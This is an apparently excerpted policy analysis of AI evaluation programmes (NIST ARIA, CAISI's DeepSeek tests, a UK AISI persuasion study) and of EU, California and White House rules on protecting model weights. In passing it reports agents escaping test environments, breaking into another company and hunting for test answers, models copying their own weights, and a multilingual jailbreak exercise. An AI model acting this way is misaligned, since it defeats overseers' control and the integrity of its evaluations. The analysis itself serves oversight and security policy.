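NIST launched a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in spring 2024. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), one aim was to fix gaps in testing that make it hard to predict how AI will work in the real world. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check whether an application does what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use the application as they normally would, then fill in a questionnaire. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA does not certify products.

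*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Testers worked on harmless tasks that stood in for serious ones, as their instructions in the full report explain (NIST, 2025). In "TV Spoilers", an application must discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stands in for keeping private or dangerous information secret. In "Meal Planner", it must respect a user's diet, which stands in for avoiding risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder" is about travel and stands in for false statements made with confidence. One suggestion to the red team was to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. These substitutes are safe to test and publish, but it is unclear whether an application that reveals the end of a series would also reveal a medical record.

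Seven annotators judged 508 conversations on questions such as whether the application had broken a rule. On that question, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 judgments. NIST turned the annotations and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the scores for single questions into a score for each of the three levels of testing, then used the highest as the application's overall score.

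The meal planner scored 6.30, the worst of the three applications with published results. That score came entirely from model testing, while red teaming gave 3.39 and field testing 2.80. An average of the three would have been 4.2. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high score rests on small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems that the annotators saw, or that the fixed prompts were unlike real use.

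The TV application also suggests that users miss things. Field testers' answers gave it a risk score of 0 on whether it had revealed spoilers, while annotators gave its field tests 3.26 for broken rules. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. (The annotators' score also counts cases in which the application withheld something it should have told the user, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.)

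The pilot was far too small to support many conclusions about the public. NIST had written in 2024 that field testing might involve several thousand people, but the published scores use ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If a problem affects one user in 100, there is an 83% chance that none of 19 testers will encounter it. Greenberg and colleagues say nobody should use the scores to rank the models, since NIST had not yet worked out the scores' margins of error.

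ARIA measures how an application behaves with one user in one sitting, and adding testers would only make the scores more precise. NIST's design document says the programme might later examine broader effects, such as those on the workforce, if it had the resources.

In October 2024, as part of ARIA, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways around their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Meta's Llama model would explain how to join terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report on the exercise was never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump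 administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The explanation is plausible but rests on anonymous sources, one of whom also said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden.

ARIA still exists, but it has apparently not produced a second round of results. In 2024 its leaders planned to cover more risks and continue testing in spring 2025, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. In June 2026 the programme's document page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only the pilot and a workshop from 2024. On 18 September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Between August and October, NIST (2026) also asked for comments on another draft evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon. NIST seems to be moving from running such tests to explaining how others could run them.

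### AI against debate champions

UK AISI and the University of Oxford published a much larger study of persuasion in June 2026 and have since revised it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text chat with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effects in the table are measured in points on the rating scale, compared with the control group.

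| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

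The AI models' advantage came mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart, so a debater who stops to check a fact is at a disadvantage.

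The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the gap of about 15 pence, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

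Most of the effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

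UK AISI doesn't share most of the study's transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building these models can decide which positions the models will argue for. A tester could check for this by asking a model to argue both sides of many issues and counting its refusals, but this would probably miss a secret loyalty.

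### From one conversation to a country

A researcher cannot estimate AI's lasting effect on a country from the 12.9 points alone, because no campaign can hold a 14-minute chat with every voter and most of the effect is gone within months. The researcher also has to know how many people have such conversations, how often, what the conversations replace, and how people adapt.

The example below uses the study's lasting effects of 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for human persuaders. All the other numbers are invented.

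| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 2% of adults | 40% of adults |
| Repetition | One conversation each | Ten each, with every one after the first adding half as much |
| What the AI replaces | A human persuader for the same cause | Nothing |
| Adaptation | People learn to discount AI arguments by half | None |
| Lasting effect on each exposed person | 1.9 ÷ 2 − 0.4 = 0.55 points | 1.9 × 5.5 = 10.5 points |
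| Average across all adults | 0.011 points | 4.2 points |

The high result is 380 times the low one, although both use the same measured effect. The effect's 95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 3.3 points, spans only a factor of about eight. A bigger laboratory study would narrow this interval but would not measure how many voters ever talk politics with a chatbot.

Even the high case doesn't account for rival campaigns, whose effects could largely cancel out if they use equally good models on the same number of people. Results could also differ for people who don't volunteer for paid surveys, or when the persuader is a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues recognise most of these limits, writing that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness and that their long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They also say future research should test whether the effects of repeated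 conversations add up.

A field trial could provide some of these numbers. A campaign might use an AI model in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare the results with those in the other half. That would measure the combined effect of exposure, repetition and replacement, at least for that campaign.

Measuring effects on employment depends even more on field data. A test can show that a model writes a market report as well as a junior analyst. The employer might then hire fewer analysts, ask the same number for more reports, or find that somebody has to check everything the model writes. Payroll records can show what employers did. Suppose that over two years the number of junior jobs falls by 10% in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and by 4% in similar occupations where it can't. AI might explain the difference of six percentage points. It might also explain less,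 because the first group could include jobs at software companies that had hired too many people before AI arrived. To separate the effect of AI from that of earlier overhiring, an economist would have to compare workers inside the same company or look at when each company started using AI. No test before release could replace this analysis, because employers haven't made their decisions yet.

### CAISI's score for Chinese narratives

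In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Most measured skill or security, but one measured how often the models repeated inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

The test asks a model politically sensitive questions and checks its answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The security news site iHLS says the test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. In a later report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST defines the score as the average percentage of CCP talking points the model agrees with per question. If a question has five talking points and the answer agrees with one, that answer scores 20%.

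NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of them, V3.1, scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1's rate was therefore roughly twice that of the American models, a gap of only two or three percentage points.

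Language made an even bigger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the problem. NIST had added questions by then, so these scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.

The test can't show where the slant comes from. A developer may have deliberately trained the model this way, or the model may have learned the slant from text that Chinese censors had shaped. American models train on some of that text too. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on Chinese media in an open training dataset called CulturaX. The evidence suggests that China's control of information also affects models built elsewhere, but it doesn't show that Beijing manipulated any American developer. So the American models' scores of 2 to 3% are a useful comparison, but not a neutral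 baseline.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a favorable reaction to the results, which said they confirm "what people have long warned". But the scores in NIST's announcement cover only one government's narratives, so they don't show which model is the most politically neutral. Someone at CAISI or one of its partners also had to decide which statements were misleading, and historians might disagree about a few of them. The politics around the release are another reason for caution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and The Decoder later suspected a political agenda behind CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag.

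None of this makes the DeepSeek scores wrong, and CAISI could answer the main objection by scoring every model on the official claims of several governments, including its own. If Khanna is right that CAISI's reports no longer cover political content, it seems to be moving away from such tests. NIST's published capability results for DeepSeek V4 cover hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

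### New names and narrower remits

UK AISI and CAISI both had "safety" in their names until 2025. In February of that year the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the exclusion of bias.

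The American change came in June, when Lutnick announced the new name and said that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST (2025) titled its presentation of the change "Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute". CAISI's tasks now include comparing American and foreign models, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, and looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". In July, according to The Decoder, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks.

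The American institute also faced possible staff cuts. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the institute had lost its leader. A smaller staff would have had to drop some subjects regardless of the institute's name.

Both governments kept some of their work on societal effects. UK AISI ran its persuasion experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, after its change of name. Persuasion counts as a security subject because a hostile state or a fraudster can use it. In the United States, NIST was ordered to take misinformation out of its general framework, and about two months later CAISI published its score for misleading Chinese narratives. The US government thus still tested for misinformation when the source was foreign. Bias in a hiring tool and a teenager's dependence on a chatbot involve no foreign attacker and are harder to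 fit into either agency's remit.

### Whether testers should keep to security

There are good practical reasons for a narrow remit. CAISI and UK AISI get early access to models and can call on people with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Both advantages matter for hacking tests, because developers can use the results to fix a model before release. They matter much less for studying employment, where the effects appear only after employers start using the model. Producing even a rough forecast of job losses would also take staff time away from cyber evaluations.

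A future administration could also misuse political tests. If a government agency scores chatbots on whether they repeat misleading narratives, that administration could add the opposition's arguments to its list of such narratives. A developer that depends on the agency's goodwill might then adjust its model even though no law requires it. Publishing the test questions would make such additions easier to spot, but developers could then train on the questions.

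The objection is that if the institutes test only for security risks, often nobody tests for effects on society. A developer has little commercial reason to find out whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. University researchers can study publicly available models, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But those experiments needed thousands of paid participants, as well as canvassers at £140 an hour, and UK AISI supported the work. Without public money, experiments of this size would probably be rare.

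The narrow remit seems right for tests before release, except that they should also cover persuasion, because a laboratory can measure part of it early and the results bear directly on fraud and foreign interference. Keeping these tests narrow is a poor reason for governments to ignore other effects on society. Statistical agencies already collect payroll data and could add questions about AI. Universities could study dependence on AI by following the same people for several years.

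These studies would still need figures that only the developers have, such as how many people discuss politics with a chatbot and how often they come back. The exposure row in the example above is a guess because those figures are missing. Totals by country and subject would be enough for many purposes, and a developer could publish them without revealing individual conversations. Studying dependence properly would require more detailed data, because researchers would have to follow individual users and perhaps read what they wrote.

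## Laws and commitments that reach inside the developer

Government testers see only what developers choose to show them, but a law can require a developer to protect its weights, explain how it does so, or report a theft. The European Union and California have passed such laws, and in September 2026 six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The EU's rules are the most detailed on protecting weights. California mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves, and the accord deals with how models behave.

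### The European duty to protect models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. "Adequate" is vague, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the Act some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text.

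Each signatory must state which attackers its defences should stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders. The Code describes the outside criminals as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Apart from the currency, this is nearly RAND's description of a crime syndicate (OC3), so the minimum is close to SL3. The Code defines insiders broadly, to include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights.

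The minimum list of attackers does not name states. A signatory must add any others it expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do. The signatory makes this judgment first, though a company whose model finds unknown software flaws would have trouble arguing that no intelligence service would want it.

An appendix lists the security measures. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the cases described earlier.

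| Measure | Where it might have helped |
| --- | --- |
| A registry of every device and place that stores unreleased weights | OpenAI overlooked a running copy of a model it was shutting down in July 2026 |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage | A thief like Ding, if he had wanted weights |
| Background checks on staff who may get access to weights, and periodic integrity tests | A spy who applies for a job |
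| Regular inspections of sensitive work areas for unauthorized people and devices | The recorder at OpenAI, if the conference room counted as sensitive |
| Isolated environments around models | The agents that reached the internet |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Poisoned documents, within the limits of filters |

The appendix also covers encryption, limits on how much data the interfaces to the weights can send out, and confidential computing "as appropriate". It contains few numbers. For example, RAND specifies how many people may work directly on the weights, whereas the Code calls only for limiting how many do. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as its models improve.

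Nearly all of these measures protect weights from theft. Only the check of training data is aimed specifically at sabotage of training, and the appendix doesn't mention second approvals for changes to training code or signatures on finished weights. It also has no measures specifically for protecting know-how. A developer could follow the whole list and still lose the kind of information at issue in the Ding and Alfozan cases, although the required monitoring of every device might have caught Ding.

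The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, which is reasonable because an attacker has little reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded. But the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones, so the commitment may cover a given model for only some months after its release. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on graduate science questions, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. A developer seeking an exemption could choose the benchmark that best supports its case, though the Code's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose counts against that.

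### What Brussels learns

Before selling a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that names the expected attackers, lists the security measures and explains how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The signatory must also attach any outside security reviews that are available and not confidential. It doesn't have to send a separate report for a model it never sells, although its duty to protect a model covers the model's whole life. OpenAI's research prototype, which carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, would probably not have needed a separate report.

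The Code is stricter about outside tests of models than about outside reviews of security. Signatories must let independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to an earlier one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They need an outside security review only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company decides whether its own experts are good enough, and a company with poor security may well have overconfident ones. The Code also calls for frequent red-team attacks, but the developer's own staff can carry them out.

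The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That month the Commission asked developers about their security practices. Developers would find it much harder to answer with general assurances if the Commission asked for the registry of weights, the list of people with unrestricted access and the results of the last red-team attack. A company that hasn't kept these records can't easily fabricate them in a week.

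### California's published promises

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company stops its own staff and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission.

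This covers theft as well as tampering, but it doesn't set a minimum. One company could promise encryption and an annual access review, while another promised everything in SL4, and both would comply if they kept their promises. The more ambitious company would take on more legal risk, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. The company may also remove details from the published version to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the original for five years.

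Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours. The penalty alone is too small to justify much spending on security, but a developer could also lose customers over a public lawsuit.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries give a government regular information about models that may never go on sale, which pre-release tests and the EU's model reports don't reliably provide. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

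But a summary can contain only what the company knows. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for about a month, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand what was happening, so a summary sent then couldn't have explained it. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company might reasonably have thought that a few agents looking for test answers fell far below that threshold.

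### Employees who report a problem

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee every month what they have done about the report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

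The new protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who guards the model weights probably qualifies, but a researcher who happens to notice that hundreds of colleagues can read a secret project may not. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

The published framework may help employees who report poor security. Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned about security for years, but poor security is not in itself illegal. If a company promises in its framework to restrict access to unreleased weights and then doesn't, it has broken the law, and an employee who reports this has a much stronger legal position.

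### Theft that nobody has to report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition includes unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so theft alone doesn't qualify. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and a California State Assembly committee analysis give the same definition.

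Suppose a thief copies a model in January and uses it in June to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The duty to report would begin when the developer discovered the incident, including the death, so the state might hear nothing during the five months when it could have warned hospitals. A separate rule requires developers to disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death, but the theft doesn't count as one until somebody has been hurt.

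The EU Code counts exfiltration itself as a serious incident, and defines it as access to, or transfer of, model weights or "associated assets" by the model or any unauthorized actor. The entries below follow the wording of the two texts, and those marked "probably" or "unclear" are interpretations.

| Event | EU Code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals weights and nobody is hurt | Report within five days | No duty |
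| Someone uses the stolen weights to kill a person | Theft due within five days, the death within ten | Report within 15 days |
| An employee plants a backdoor and nobody is hurt | Unclear; due within five days if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably no duty |
| An engineer copies training code | Unclear; the code may be an associated asset | No duty |
| Agents break into another company | Report within five days | Probably no duty, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk |

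The five days begin when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days after that.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition that also includes theft resulting in damage to or loss of property. This affects which employees the law protects but not what the company must report.

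If California's SB 53 dropped its injury requirement for stolen weights, the state would learn of thefts that hurt no one and could at least warn likely targets. The change would add very few reports, since the public record contains no confirmed theft so far. The case for keeping the requirement is that an emergency office can't recover stolen weights, a developer would do better to call the FBI, and every report is another document that could leak, though SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential. The law's annual review is unlikely to prompt the change, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of an incident.

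Other states have followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. These could be the first audits in the United States to give an outsider a legal right to check a frontier developer's promises every year. Their value for security will depend on whether auditors examine access to the weights or only review documents.

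### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
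- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates. According to CNA, the companies will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place.

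The accord is about what models do. The controls in its top layer address model behavior, and the other three layers (the team, the auditor and the board committee) check those controls. All four layers could work perfectly without anyone noticing that a spy had copied the weights. The accord does cover one kind of insider, the developer's own model. This focus is understandable, because three signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

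The companies could still widen the accord. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and nothing in the accord prevents them from including a registry of weights or a limit on who may copy them. California's SB 53 might also give the commitments some legal force. It requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a signatory that writes the accord's controls into that framework could pay a penalty for ignoring them.

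### What a company's own report can show

Most of these rules depend on what companies report about themselves. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that its security protects against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but does not claim that it protects against states or sophisticated insiders.

This narrower claim is much more useful than a promise of "industry-leading security", because readers can see where the protection stops. It also suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider itself ready for SL4. But readers can't check the claim, and its meaning depends mostly on the word "unsophisticated". Ding used a simple method but understood Google's systems well, so a company could change its description of someone like him from unsophisticated to sophisticated after a theft.

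The claim also appears narrower than the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed. The Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, senior researchers and people planted by industrial spies, and a defence against only unsophisticated insiders seems unlikely to stop them. The report leaves open whether Anthropic plans for these people in documents that only the AI Office can read, or has measures against them that it doesn't trust enough to claim publicly.

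Regulators should be careful about punishing this kind of honesty. If they investigate companies that admit a weakness but not those that write vaguely, the next round of reports will be vaguer. A better response is an outside test, in which a red team with an ordinary employee's login could try to copy the weights. The result would show whether the claim is true and what "unsophisticated" means in practice. Self-reports also omit whatever the company hasn't noticed, such as the intrusions that Anthropic later found in its old test runs.

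Outsiders who assess developers' frameworks face the same limits. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), cites a comparison of frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies drew on different security standards, including NIST's catalogue, RAND's levels and accountants' rules for service providers, and differed in how they measured models' abilities and when they would add protection. Mitch and colleagues conclude that security is probably uneven across the industry. An assessor who reads only the frameworks can identify missing promises but can't tell whether a company has kept the ones it made, so the resulting grade is best treated as a rating of the documents.

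### What makes inspection work

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They found that a working system needs an overseer with enough authority and skill, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Systems that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security.

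The power grid shows why the authority to enforce standards matters. An industry body ran voluntary standards for the grid for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. After the 2003 blackout, Congress gave the body power to penalize companies that broke the rules. The White House Accord resembles the earlier, voluntary stage. Nuclear regulators have a stronger tool, because a plant can't operate without a licence that includes security conditions.

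The health sector had legal requirements but too few people to check compliance. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, to as few as 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. In 2024 an official review found that the audits were too narrow to judge whether electronic health records were safe. An audit of an AI developer that checks only "model safety" could be too narrow in the same way.

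AI has an advantage here because there are so few frontier developers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security rules wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which would be six or seven for each of 15 developers. That is enough to know a company fairly well, although the unit has other work. The experts also warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years.

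Verification can fail even when staff are available. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An AI regulator could test its auditors by planting a few flaws in a practice system and counting how many they find. Slow approval is also a problem. When the government's process for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services.

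Requirements also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The law authorising the department's chemical security programme then expired in 2023, so the agency could no longer enforce the programme. A rule written for AI developers ten years ago would not have mentioned agents that attack their own test environments.

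A good inspection of an AI developer could begin with its registry of model weights. If 5% of the copies listed there lack the required protection, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A forgotten copy won't be listed, so the inspector has to search the network for large files that shouldn't be there. The inspector also has to check what some randomly chosen employees' accounts can open. All of this requires access that government model testers don't appear to have today.

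Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security at AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval as a condition for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
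| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgments, since Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to determine which of the older systems produced the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The system in the top row is also the least tested for AI, and it could easily turn out worse than the table suggests if it is badly staffed. Still, the electricity and health examples suggest that a system without both penalties and inspectors is unlikely to achieve much.

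### The case for state involvement

The strongest argument for government involvement is that companies can't defend themselves against intelligence services using only the information they are allowed to have. A government agency may learn that a foreign service is exploiting a flaw in the login software a developer uses, or has bribed someone at one of its suppliers. However much the developer spends on security, it could still fail to find this out in time. Mitch and colleagues propose better channels for sharing intelligence. They also propose giving developers access to the government's penetration testers and personnel vetting programmes.

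Vetting is the clearest example. A company can call an applicant's former employers and check for convictions, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts abroad. Under RAND's limits for SL3, at most 70 people per developer could copy the weights or work on them directly. That would mean vetting at most 350 people across the five developers that have agreements with CAISI, which seems manageable even if each investigation takes months.

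Government vetting has drawbacks. Full security clearances are generally for citizens, so a developer that relied on them would exclude many of its best researchers from the most important work. A lighter check open to permanent residents would exclude fewer of them. Vetting also gives the government influence over whom a company employs, which a future administration could misuse. Finally, vetting misses some people, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents after passing it.

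There is also an economic argument for mandatory standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of having a model stolen. The theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and better security would prevent it for $50 million a year. The company's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, so it won't buy the protection, even though the combined expected loss is $110 million a year. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down for security can't be sure its rivals will do the same. An enforced common standard reduces that worry.

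Government standards could also solve an antitrust problem for the companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the accord signatories' plan to set standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, but the evaluation might again mean testing models rather than security inside the developer.

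### The case for leaving it to companies

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights. They also have the money and many of the best engineers, and they know their systems far better than a visiting inspector would. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, faster than any regulator could have written a useful rule.

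Detailed rules can also do harm. A company that has to satisfy a checklist may have its best people spend their time on documents instead of on finding flaws. Large developers can spare the staff for this more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. If the rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, they could shrink the American lead that the security was supposed to protect.

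These are good arguments against letting officials choose a developer's software or design its network, but weaker ones against imposing any obligation at all. OpenAI's fast response came after its agents broke into another company and after employees, by their account, warned about security for years. A company's interest in its own property also doesn't cover the harm a stolen model does to other people.

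The EU Code is a reasonable compromise on method because signatories can replace a listed measure with one that works as well. It would be stronger with a mandatory outside security review, at least for developers whose models are clearly ahead of anything open-weight. Limiting the review to those developers would leave a small company with an older model little to do. In the United States, companies would probably resist least if the government shared intelligence with them and vetted the few people who can copy weights, since they can't buy either service. Inspections will be harder to agree on, but without them the government would be trusting its secrets to companies whose security it had never checked.
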